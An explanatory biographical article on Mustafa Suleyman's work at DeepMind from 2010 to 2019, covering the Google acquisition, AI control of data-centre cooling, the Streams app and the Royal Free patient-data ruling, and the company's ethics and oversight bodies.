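# Mustafa Suleyman at DeepMind, 2010–2019: applied AI, health and ethics

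## Founding DeepMind, the sale to Google and the data-centre cooling work

Mustafa Suleyman is a British technology executive who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman then ran its applied division, which looked for practical uses for the laboratory's research, and led its work on ethics. He went on leave in 2019, took a policy post at Google at the end of that year and left in 2022. After co-founding another start-up, Inflection AI, he became chief executive of Microsoft AI. Herrera (2026) interviewed him in that role about safety cooperation between laboratories in *Microsoft AI chief*. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Hassabis led DeepMind until August 2026, when he gave up the title of chief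 executive to become chairman.

Suleyman has no technical training. He was studying philosophy and theology at Oxford when he dropped out at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims. MDWiki's *Mustafa Suleyman* identifies it as the Muslim Youth Helpline, which he started with a university friend, Mohammed Mamdani. The Berggruen Institute's speaker biography, *Mustafa Suleyman*, ranks it among the largest mental health support services of its kind in the UK. The RSA's *Mustafa Suleyman* uses almost identical wording, so the description probably came from Suleyman or his office.

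He next worked on human rights policy for Ken Livingstone, then Mayor of London, and later helped start Reos Partners, a consultancy that applies conflict resolution methods to social problems. Its clients included the United Nations, the US and Dutch governments, Shell and the conservation charity WWF, according to a CNBC report that The Standard carried.

The other two founders supplied the science. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. The two had met at University College London and wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Suleyman, who had known Hassabis since childhood, brought experience of running organisations and negotiating, and became chief product officer. The title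 was odd for a laboratory with almost nothing to sell, but it fits his later work. The early investors included Founders Fund, the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-Shing and Elon Musk.

### The sale to Google

Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind and held talks with its founders in 2013, but the talks ended without a deal. Google's purchase became public in January 2014. Suleyman and Hassabis both took part in the negotiations, and the founders obtained conditions on the ethical use of their technology. Neither side published the contract, so accounts of who pressed for what rest on the memories of people involved, and it is hard to say how much of the outcome was Suleyman's doing.

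Google did not disclose what it paid for DeepMind, so the price is uncertain. Press reports at the time put it at £400 million or $500 million, CNBC reported $600 million, and the biography at the Berggruen Institute gives $650 million. Currency conversion explains some of the spread. A pound bought about $1.65 in January 2014, so £400 million was roughly $660 million, close to the biography's $650 million. The $500 million figure is a separate estimate that no exchange rate of the time reconciles with the others.

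In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new holding company, Alphabet, which also owns a set of more independent companies called "bets". By then Suleyman was running DeepMind Applied, the division that sought uses for the laboratory's research in health, energy and Google's own products. The product work was called "DeepMind for Google", according to the World Economic Forum's *Mustafa Suleyman*. A biography from Greylock, the venture capital firm he joined in 2022, lists Android, hardware, the Play store and the cloud business among the parts of Google that his teams worked with. DeepMind Health launched in February 2016. The energy project that made the division well known began a few weeks later with an email from a Google engineer.

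### The engineer's idea

Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer who helped Google design and operate its data centres, recounted his approach to DeepMind in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. In 2013 he took an online course in machine learning and began to analyse data-centre records in his "20 percent time", which Google let staff spend on their own projects. After watching AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, he wrote to Suleyman, whom he did not yet work for, under the subject line "Reinforcement learning plus data centers equals awesome?" In reinforcement learning, a program improves by acting and measuring the results against a goal.

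Gao argued that cooling a data centre resembles a game. It has a score to minimise (energy), moves (pump speeds, temperature settings, machines to switch on or off) and rules (the limits that keep the equipment safe). Two weeks later Suleyman flew to California with a team from DeepMind, and the two groups began to plan the project.

Computers are useful for controlling data-centre cooling mostly because there are so many possible combinations of settings. Gao's simplified example has ten machines with ten possible settings each, which gives ten billion combinations, and real plants have many more machines. The best combination also changes with the weather, the computing load and the wear on the equipment. Engineers traditionally rely on fixed rules and experience, so they try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

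### The 2016 system

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described the first version. Thousands of sensors in Google's data centres had already recorded temperatures, power use, pump speeds and settings. The team used this data to train an ensemble of neural networks, a group of networks whose predictions of the same quantity can be combined. The ensemble predicted future power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of a data centre's efficiency. PUE is the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computers use, so 1.0 would mean no overhead. Two further ensembles predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to identify any recommendation that would lower PUE but push the plant outside its operating limits.

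The 2016 system only made recommendations, which engineers reviewed, entering the ones they accepted by hand. Gao remembered standing with plant operators at a site in Iowa and thinking the advice had to be wrong. They tried it anyway, and energy use dropped.

Evans and Gao reported a cut of "up to 40 percent" in the energy used for cooling, but later in the same post they wrote that the system achieved 40% "consistently". They based this on a test at one live data centre, though Gao later spoke of "a couple of data centers". Their graph of a typical day showed PUE falling when the operators turned the recommendations on and jumping back when they turned them off. This is decent evidence that the effect was real, but much weaker evidence of its size over a year, because the post doesn't give the length of the test or the weather and load during it.

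The second figure in the post, a 15% cut in "PUE overhead", has caused more confusion. Overhead is the part of PUE above 1.0. If a data centre has a PUE of 1.12, every 100 units of energy used for computing require another 12 units of overhead. A 15% cut reduces the 12 units to 10.2, so total energy falls from 112 units to 110.2, or about 1.6%. This is consistent with the 40% cut in cooling energy if cooling accounts for 4.5 of the 12 units, since 40% of 4.5 is also 1.8 units.

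Some press reports left out the word "overhead". eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) reported on the day of the announcement that overall energy use had fallen by 15%. In the example, that would mean saving 16.8 units, more than the entire overhead. Data Centre Magazine (2026) made the same mistake, reporting a 15% improvement in overall PUE, which would take a site at 1.12 to about 0.95, a physically impossible value. A saving of 1.6% is about a tenth of what many readers understood, but it is still worth a good deal of money to a company that, by Gao's account, spent billions of dollars on electricity.

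### Direct control in 2018

The operators asked for the system to be automated. They had learned some useful practices from its recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort. Gao said people were tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for instructions. By his account, Suleyman and Joe Kava, who led Google's data centres, decided to automate fully.

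*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the new system worked. Every five minutes, software in Google's cloud took a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software discarded any that would break a safety constraint and sent the data centre the remaining option with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system checked the instruction against its own limits before acting on it.

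That double check was one of eight safety mechanisms. In another, the software estimated its confidence in each action and discarded those with low confidence. If the AI broke a constraint, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could take back control at any time and return to the ordinary rules. Google also confined the system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability.

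Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of around 30% compared with the plant's record before AI control. They measured savings in kilowatts per ton, the energy needed for a given amount of cooling. The improvement rose from 12% at launch to about 30% over nine months, which they attributed to the growing supply of data.

The 40% and 30% figures were measured differently. The earlier 40% came from switching recommendations on and off at a test site, and the later 30% from comparing several months of operation with past performance. The historical comparison has a weakness, because cooling takes less energy in cold weather and the nine months covered several seasons. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the data-centre operators, praised the system for using winter conditions to produce colder water. That was a real gain, but some of the rise from 12% to 30% may have come from the change of seasons.

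### A stricter test in other buildings

Google and DeepMind never published a controlled trial from the data centres. The closest equivalent is a later experiment on ordinary buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested what they called a similar algorithm with Trane Technologies, a maker of building controls. The two sites were a cooling plant serving a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

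The method was broadly the same, but the description is much more detailed. At each step the program evaluated about 100,000 possible actions, excluded those it predicted would break one of 24 limits on the state of the plant, and chose from the rest mainly by predicted energy use. It retrained every day on the latest data. To measure the effect fairly, the team alternated daily between the AI and Trane's conventional controller for three months. They discarded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

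The savings were 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed-use complex. These figures are more trustworthy than the earlier ones, but they do not necessarily mean that the data-centre savings were inflated threefold. The commercial plants had several chillers to coordinate, and demand varied with the number of people in the building, whereas a Google data centre has a fairly steady load. Trane had also tuned its own controller before the trial, which made it harder to improve on. The savings again grew over the months, and Luo and colleagues listed three possible reasons: a better model from more data, software fixes, and cooler autumn weather. Factors other than data may also have contributed to the improvement in the nine-month graph from 2018, which Gamble and Gao explained by data alone.

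Sources disagree about what kind of AI Google's system was. Gao has always called it reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the Trane trials as reinforcement learning but excludes the data centres until a public primary source shows that their controller was more than a predictive one. That seems right for the 2016 version, which, according to the published description, learned from old records and left any action to people. The 2018 version is harder to classify. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, treated it as the forerunner of their own reinforcement learning system, but cited only the 2018 blog post for it.

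### What became of the system

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) called the 40% figure the industry's best-known benchmark, but warned that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could save. How widely Google uses the system today is unclear. The 2018 post mentioned "multiple" data centres. Data Centre Magazine reports that the system runs across the global fleet, but the magazine also got the PUE figure wrong, so its claim is weak evidence.

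Google's recent publications on cooling are mostly about hardware and water. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, against 1.54 for the operators in an industry survey. At 1.09, a 15% cut in overhead would save only about 1.2% of total energy. Chip heat is also now the main influence on cooling design, though software that picks good settings can still help in a liquid-cooled plant. Google's public move to liquid cooling for its AI chips dates to 2018, and its liquid-cooled capacity had reached about one gigawatt by 2024, according to slides from Hot Chips (2025), a conference on chip design. The newest chips routinely exceed 1,000 watts each, more than standard air cooling can handle, according to *Introducing Brazos* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026), which presents a liquid-cooling unit for older, air-cooled halls.

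### Who deserves the credit

CNBC reported that Suleyman "successfully led a project" that cut Google's cooling energy, and Greylock's biography says he led the teams that invented and deployed the system. These descriptions fairly reflect his rank, but others did the technical work. In the first announcement, Richard Evans and Jim Gao wrote that Google had been applying machine learning to its data centres for two years before July 2016 and that DeepMind's researchers had joined only in the last few months of that period. Google's copy of the second announcement, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (2018), adds Amanda Gasparik of Google to the two DeepMind names, Gamble and Gao. Patent Leaderboard's *Jim Gao* lists Gao, Evans and four others, but not Suleyman, as the inventors on the patent for optimising data-centre controls with neural networks.

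Less can be credited to Suleyman personally, and the evidence for it is Gao's recollection. Suleyman answered a speculative email from an engineer in another part of the company, crossed the Atlantic with a team within two weeks, and later agreed with Kava to let the software run the machines. Gao has sold similar technology since leaving, so he has reasons to tell the story favourably, but I see no reason for him to exaggerate Suleyman's part.

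### The National Grid talks and Gao's departure

DeepMind hoped to repeat the result on a national scale. In March 2017 Hassabis told the Financial Times that the company was in early talks with National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity transmission network. He said it "would be amazing" to save 10% of the country's energy use through optimisation alone, as reprinted in Environment+Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI* (2017). Silicon UK's *Google DeepMind In Talks With UK National Grid* quoted a more cautious National Grid spokesperson, who described "the very early stages of looking at the potential" of such work.

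No project followed. CNBC described the talks as Suleyman's and reported that they "didn't materialize", without giving a reason. The hoped-for 10% had not been tested in a trial, and the cooling work offered little support for it. In a data centre, one company owned the plant, the sensors and the records, and could test a new controller on a single site, whereas a grid operator has to match supply and demand across a whole country at every moment. When the podcast's hosts asked Gao years later how much energy AI could save by balancing a grid, he said the benefit would be more in lower costs and better coordination than in energy saved.

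Gao had by then left to work on industrial plants. In 2019 he founded Phaidra with Veda Panneershelvam, an AlphaGo engineer who had joined him on the cooling project, and Katie Hoffman, an industrial controls specialist, according to Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise*. His explanation is directly relevant to the division Suleyman had built. Gao said DeepMind's technology was extraordinary but would have little effect on the world until someone turned it into a product, which he estimated was a hundred or a thousand times more work. He and his co-founders concluded that they would have to leave to do it.

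## DeepMind Health and the Royal Free patient data

In health, Suleyman tried to build the kind of finished product that Gao thought DeepMind's technology needed. DeepMind Health, part of the applied division, made Streams, a phone app for hospital staff, and ran research projects that used machine learning to read medical scans. Almost all the controversy was about Streams, which contained no machine learning.

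Suleyman's plans went beyond one app. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, collected his talks from 2016, in which he described a "truly digital NHS" (the National Health Service, Britain's public health system). He wanted to combine patient information from a hundred or more databases into a single underlying record, so that small companies could build specialist apps on top of it using an open standard for exchanging health records. In September 2016 he told a festival audience that DeepMind Health was the company's "first business that's facing outwards".

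DeepMind did the early work for free, with the idea that it would later take a share of what hospitals saved. By June 2018 it was describing a more conventional business model. It told the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), a group of outside experts it had appointed to scrutinise its health work, that in the near term it would charge hospitals "a fair fee" and, where possible, tie payments to measurable improvements for patients. The panel found that DeepMind had still not settled parts of the model and urged it to publish its proposals.

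### From blood test to alert

DeepMind built Streams with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs the Royal Free, Barnet and Chase Farm hospitals. Clinicians from the trust approached the company in July 2015 for help with acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function linked to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. AKI has few early symptoms, so doctors mostly detect it from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. At the Royal Free, doctors usually read these results on desktop computers, in batches at the end of the day.

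With Streams, the hospital's laboratory system sent each creatinine result to the app's servers as soon as it was ready. The software applied a standard NHS rule, which compares the new result with the patient's earlier ones. Roughly speaking, one and a half times the patient's normal level counts as stage 1 acute kidney injury, double as stage 2 and triple as stage 3. If the result met the threshold, the app alerted a kidney specialist by iPhone and showed the patient's creatinine trend, any dangerous complications and the medical history. The specialist could then decide who needed to be seen first.

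Kidney specialists and biochemists had written the rule, and NHS England had told hospitals to adopt it in 2014. DeepMind's contribution was to get the warning and the relevant records to the right person quickly. Many people assumed that the app used AI because an AI company had made it. Eileen Burbidge, a member of the company's own review panel, apparently assumed this too, and Quartz reported that DeepMind had to correct her after a press briefing.

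### Did it help patients?

Early claims by Suleyman and his colleagues that nurses were saving up to two hours a day were anecdotal. The main published test is *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (2019), which Connell, Montgomery and colleagues wrote with Suleyman and several others from DeepMind. They studied patients who already had AKI when they arrived at the emergency department, comparing the Royal Free before the launch (May 2016 to January 2017) and after it (May to September 2017). Barnet, which did not have the app, was the control.

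The primary outcome was whether a patient's creatinine had returned to within 120% of its normal level by the time they left hospital. The team found no immediate change in the recovery rate when the hospital introduced the app. The odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no effect, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.87 was wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. Recovery rates at the Royal Free began to improve from week to week, but the change in trend was not significantly different from Barnet's. The study also found no convincing effect on deaths or the other clinical outcomes.

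Staff did notice AKI more reliably. In a sample of patients' notes, the share of unrecognised cases fell from 12.4% to 3.3%, and specialists typically reviewed an alert within 11.5 minutes. The data came from the Royal Free alone, so other changes there could explain some of the improvement. The hospital had also introduced a specialist response team and a treatment protocol with the app, and the study couldn't separate their effects. The package as a whole seems to have sped up recognition, but its benefit to patients remained unproven.

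DeepMind's AI research with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London went better. It used optical coherence tomography scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina. De Fauw and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. One neural network mapped the tissues in each scan, and another used the map to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently the patient needed a specialist. They trained the second network on 14,884 scans and tested the system on 997 patients. It made the wrong referral decision in 5.5% of cases, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists working from the scans alone. When the specialists could also see photographs of the eye and clinical notes, they did about as well as the system. The test used past cases, so it couldn't show whether using the system would improve patients' sight.

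Unlike the Royal Free, Moorfields removed identifying details before sharing its scans, had research approval for the project, and kept control of the cleaned-up dataset that DeepMind produced.

### The 2015 agreement

The Royal Free signed an information sharing agreement with Google UK on 29 September 2015, according to Powles and Hodson and the later court judgments. The legal blog Inside Privacy gives 30 September. The agreement covered about 1.6 million patients, whose identifiable records began moving to servers used by DeepMind that autumn. The records included five years of blood tests, along with admissions, discharges and visits to accident and emergency. Some records were unrelated to kidneys, such as those of treatment for broken bones.

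The eight-page agreement also let Google go beyond a kidney app and build tools for detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It did not rule out using AI on the data. In October 2015 DeepMind applied for ethics approval for a project to predict AKI with machine learning, and received it the next month. Google and DeepMind later told the High Court that the project was part of a wider one, "Patient Rescue", which they did not pursue. A further memorandum in January 2016 included plans for software to predict deaths and readmissions and manage hospital beds.

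Patients did not know about this. When DeepMind announced its work with the Royal Free in February 2016, it did not say how many records it held or what they contained. *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the data sharing on 29 April 2016. Google replied that DeepMind was only building an app for kidney disease and would not use everything the agreement allowed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation in May.

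In November 2016 the Royal Free ended the agreement with Google UK and signed more detailed contracts with DeepMind itself. Powis, the trust's medical director, sent the contracts to Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality. Powis also copied the letter to Suleyman (Powis, 2016).

### Was testing the app part of patients' care?

NHS staff can share a patient's records without asking when they need them to treat that patient, because the law treats seeking treatment as consent. The Royal Free relied on this rule, known as direct care, for the whole transfer. It argued that any patient might develop AKI and that the app's purpose was to treat it.

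Powles and Hodson objected to the number of people involved. AKI affected about one in six inpatients by the trust's own figures, so most of the people in the dataset would never need the app. Some had never had the blood test and others had died. DeepMind and the Royal Free said the paper misrepresented how the NHS uses technology, because every hospital has IT systems that hold patients' current and past records. Hodson was not a neutral observer, since he had broken the *New Scientist* story.

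DeepMind's reply is partly convincing for an app in daily use, because nobody knows in advance who will get AKI, and doctors need earlier blood tests to interpret a new one. But the reply doesn't explain why DeepMind needed the records of people who had left the hospital years before, and it is an even weaker justification for the transfer in 2015, when no doctor was yet using Streams to treat anyone.

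Caldicott objected to that earlier stage. In her December 2016 letter to the trust, the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), she wrote that developing new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the finished product would provide it. She also did not believe the sharing matched what patients would reasonably expect, as implied consent requires. BloombergQuint's *DeepMind's Access to U.K. Health Data Deemed `Inappropriate'* (2017) reported, when a later letter leaked, that she thought the main aim of the pilot was to check that the app worked. Such testing does not itself treat the patients whose records it uses.

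The trust could have applied under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 for permission to use confidential records without consent. It never did, though Powles and Hodson doubted that the project would have qualified. Another option was to test the app with simulated data. DeepMind had used made-up records while designing the app, and by 2017 had built a large set of simulated hospital data for testing.

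### The ICO's ruling

The ICO ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. In the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said patients would not have expected the trust to use their information in this way. Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* (2017) also quoted her reasoning that patients who did not know about the transfer could not object to it, and that the number of records was "excessive".

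A later disclosure strengthens that last criticism. Google told the High Court that safety testing had used the data of only 200 to 300 patients. The claimant's lawyers disputed this, and the appeal judges did not resolve the dispute. If Google was right, DeepMind received several thousand times as many patients' records as it used in the tests.

The ICO ruled against the Royal Free because it treated the hospital as the "data controller" and DeepMind as its "data processor". Under the 1998 Act, the controller decided why and how to use personal data, the processor handled the data on the controller's behalf, and most of the legal duties fell on the controller. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the main failings would have been the same if the hospital had tested the app on its own.

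Whether DeepMind was only a processor is more debatable. Powles and Hodson argued that it had so much freedom over how to store, structure and analyse the records that it was probably a joint controller, whatever the contract called it. The review panel commissioned its own legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the firm Mills & Reeve, who found that DeepMind had acted only as a processor and had not breached confidence or its contracts. The ICO agreed with him, so it made no formal finding against DeepMind.

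The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000. It asked instead for a signed undertaking, which let the project continue. The trust had to:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials
- explain how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients in future trials
- complete a privacy impact assessment
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the ICO.

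On the same day, Suleyman and Dominic King, DeepMind Health's clinical lead, apologised in a post titled *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* (Suleyman and King, 2017). They wrote that they had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data. They had concentrated on what doctors and nurses wanted and neglected patients and the public: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." They also admitted that the first agreement lacked detail and that they should have publicised the work in 2015. The apology was fuller than companies usually give, but they did not accept legal fault. They emphasised that the findings were about the Royal Free and that DeepMind had acted on the trust's instructions.

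The audit, by a firm of solicitors, came out in May 2018 and found that the Royal Free had not breached its duty of confidence, because testing Streams could count as direct care. The regulators had already rejected that conclusion, and Caldicott still disagreed with it after the audit.

### The claim for damages

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He first sued under data protection law, but dropped that claim after the Supreme Court rejected a similar one against Google in 2021. He then claimed for misuse of private information. In *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), Mrs Justice Williams struck out the claim in the High Court, and the Court of Appeal upheld her decision in December 2024.

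The claim failed because of its form. In England one person can sue on behalf of many others only if they all have "the same interest" in the claim. Both sides accepted that this meant every member of the group needed a realistic chance of winning. The courts therefore considered the weakest case the group could contain: someone who had visited hospital once about nothing sensitive, whose record contained little about their condition, who was not upset by the transfer and had already made the same information public. They found that this person had no realistic chance of winning, so they rejected the whole claim.

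In *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, the appeal judges, Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024), said they had not ruled that the transfer was lawful or that individual patients had no case. Both sides accepted that individual claims might succeed if patients brought them in time. The judges also left open where direct care ends, though Williams had found that it covered "some, but by no means all" of the disputed uses. Google's lawyers had pointed to two patients who spoke to newspapers about their treatment, one of them Prismall, who was supporting an organ donation campaign. The judges called this use of the patients' altruism "not an attractive one".

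### The Independent Review Panel

The review panel was Suleyman's attempt to show that a company owned by Google could accept outside criticism. Its nine unpaid members included the chair, former MP Julian Huppert; Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*; and Matthew Taylor, head of the RSA. Suleyman wrote in the first report that he had not known any of them beforehand and wanted people who would "yell at us".

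The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described unusual freedoms for its members, who signed no confidentiality agreements, could speak to the press, chose their own topics and could hire experts without DeepMind's approval. The company gave them £50,000 a year. They spent £59,315 in the first year, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. Their one obligation was to publish an annual report. They could embarrass DeepMind but could not stop a project or block a contract.

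Suleyman and King later wrote that they had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The dates don't really support this. According to the panel's reports, DeepMind announced the panel together with DeepMind Health in February 2016, only two months before the *New Scientist* story. The Science Media Centre dates the invitations to June 2016, after the story.

The panel published its first report two days after the ICO's ruling. Security consultants hired by the panel found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one of medium severity, and praised its data centre. BBC News' *Google NHS deal rebuked again by DeepMind panel* reported that the panel agreed the original deal was "illegal". The report's chapter on the law was milder, criticising the agreement's "lack of clarity" and leaving the question of the hospital's compliance to the ICO.

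The second report, in June 2018, set out twelve principles for health technology companies. DeepMind had made promises that went further than the law required, and the panel asked whether Alphabet could overrule them or a new chief executive could drop them. It recommended finding ways to make the promises last. It also noted that the breast-screening project would use Google's cloud service, which some people might see as already breaking the promise to keep data unconnected to Google.

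### The move to Google and the end of Streams

In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google as part of a new health division. It also closed the panel, saying that a body set up to oversee a British company was unlikely to suit a global operation.

Critics accused DeepMind of breaking its word, because it had said publicly that Royal Free data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Powles called the announcement a demolition of trust. DeepMind answered that patient data remained under the hospitals' control and that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent. Most of the contracts moved in 2019, though Yeovil District Hospital chose not to continue.

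DeepMind's answer dealt with who controlled the records, and there is no evidence that Google combined them with its users' accounts. But the promise had also covered Google's products, and Streams was about to become one, so the critics were right on that point. Powles and Hodson had warned in 2017 that the promise had little legal force, and the panel had raised much the same problem just before DeepMind disbanded it.

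Sebastian Mallaby (2026) reported that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, objected to this kind of openness, complaining that outsiders would use such a platform for their own ends. The panel's record gives that worry little support. Its members were completely free to attack DeepMind in public, but their reports contained as much praise as criticism, and their legal advice cleared the company.

The Royal Free stopped using Streams to detect AKI in about November 2019, months after the evaluation appeared. Google, the app's new owner, announced in August 2021 that it would withdraw Streams, and the Royal Free had stopped using it completely by 31 January 2023.

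## Attempts at outside oversight: the Partnership on AI, Ethics & Society and independence from Google

The health panel dealt with one division, but DeepMind's founders also wanted outside checks on the whole laboratory, especially on what Google could do with DeepMind's technology. They had asked for these before the sale, and Suleyman spent much of his time at Google trying to get them.

### The conditions of the sale

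As conditions of buying DeepMind, Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance work. A former Google DeepMind researcher, writing in Transformer in 2026, quoted Hassabis as saying that the agreement ruled out any use for "military or intelligence purposes". *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, describes Suleyman as the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics board.

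By Mallaby's account, the board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and agreed on nothing. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans there, and that December they were among the backers of OpenAI, a new rival laboratory. Hassabis was angry that the two had used what they heard "to double-cross him", according to Mallaby, whom the LessWrong review quotes. DeepMind had wanted overseers who understood AI and had influence, but some such people could also compete with it.

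Other accounts of the board are hard to reconcile with this one. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) repeated a Guardian report that the board convened in early 2016. In an interview for WIRED UK's *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (2017), Suleyman called the board "reasonably successful", which was generous given that it had met once and decided nothing.

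He may have been thinking of a different arrangement. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine *1843*, Hodson reported that before the sale the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if DeepMind ever built it. One unnamed source said the agreement had solid legal force, and another said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

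Even if Hodson's sources were right, the board's main power was over something that did not yet exist. Suleyman told WIRED UK that the board was concerned with problems 10, 20 or 30 years away. Products such as Streams needed some other form of oversight.

### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to study the effects of AI and recommend good practice. DeepMind was also a founding member. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that the five companies would each have one of the ten board seats and people from universities and non-profits would fill the rest. Google's seat went to DeepMind, so Suleyman represented both DeepMind and its parent company. He and Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory, became the founding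 co-chairs.

In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote that the field needed "new models of open collaboration and accountability". The organisation was better equipped for collaboration than for accountability. It could do research, hold discussions and publish recommendations, but it had no power to inspect members' products or penalise them for ignoring its advice. It also said it did not intend to lobby governments, which could have made its recommendations compulsory. Horvitz and Suleyman told prospective members in a letter that the partners would decide what the organisation did.

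The founding companies funded the partnership, promising an undisclosed sum over several years. Horvitz nevertheless said in Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* that the organisation would be "fiercely independent", with outsiders on the board to balance the companies. The American Civil Liberties Union joined early. Axios (2017) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which both regularly criticise technology companies, had joined by December of that year.

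The Partnership on AI started slowly. Its first executive director, Terah Lyons, arrived only in October 2017, a year after the launch, according to the encyclopedia article *Partnership on AI*. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* complained that month that the Partnership had done little since May except retweet its board members. Suleyman replied to similar criticism in WIRED UK that the Partnership's staff was growing and that it would soon commission research. In *DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman*, a January 2018 article, he wrote that the Partnership would let technologists and activists take part "on an equal footing".

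Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It wrote in its letter that civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership and that membership had not changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult such groups systematically. Part of the dispute was over Access Now's wish to ban facial recognition and other technologies for mass surveillance, which a body that included companies selling AI was never likely to agree to. But its complaint about consultation didn't depend on the ban, and Suleyman had promised that consultation.

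The Partnership launched a public database of AI incidents in November 2020 and still brings companies and campaigners together. It is the most durable of the bodies Suleyman helped to create in these years, perhaps because it required so little of its members.

### DeepMind Ethics & Society

DeepMind opened its own research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, on 3 October 2017, after about 18 months of preparation. Its leaders were Sean Legassick, a technology consultant, and Verity Harding, a former government adviser who had managed policy for Google in Europe. They had about eight staff and planned to have 25 within a year. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that the unit aimed to show engineers how to apply ethical principles in their work and to help the public prepare for the effects of AI and shape them.

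The research covered six themes:

- privacy, transparency and fairness
- economic effects
- governance and accountability
- managing the risks of AI
- morality and values
- using AI on the world's major problems.

Six outside fellows advised the unit and reviewed its research. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the diplomat Christiana Figueres and the computer scientist Edward Felten. DeepMind did not pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. The unit also worked with outside institutions, including the AI Now Institute in New York and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and planned to fund research by others. One early result was a series of public lectures in 2018 with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences (Royal Society, 2017). The unit promised to publish all its own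 research online, starting in 2018.

Suleyman acted as a senior sponsor of the unit. In WIRED UK he presented it to the public, promised to fund independent research, and traced the idea to his years as an activist before DeepMind. He said he wanted "to start to do the work ourselves that I don't see happening elsewhere". He also wanted anthropologists, sociologists and specialists in bias and autonomous weapons to work alongside DeepMind's engineers, because he thought engineers would learn more from colleagues than from reading a paper. Legassick and Harding ran the unit, and their launch post does not mention him. Suleyman's website mentions ethics only as one of the areas in which "we worked" at DeepMind. There is no good evidence that he chose the unit's research questions or edited its findings.

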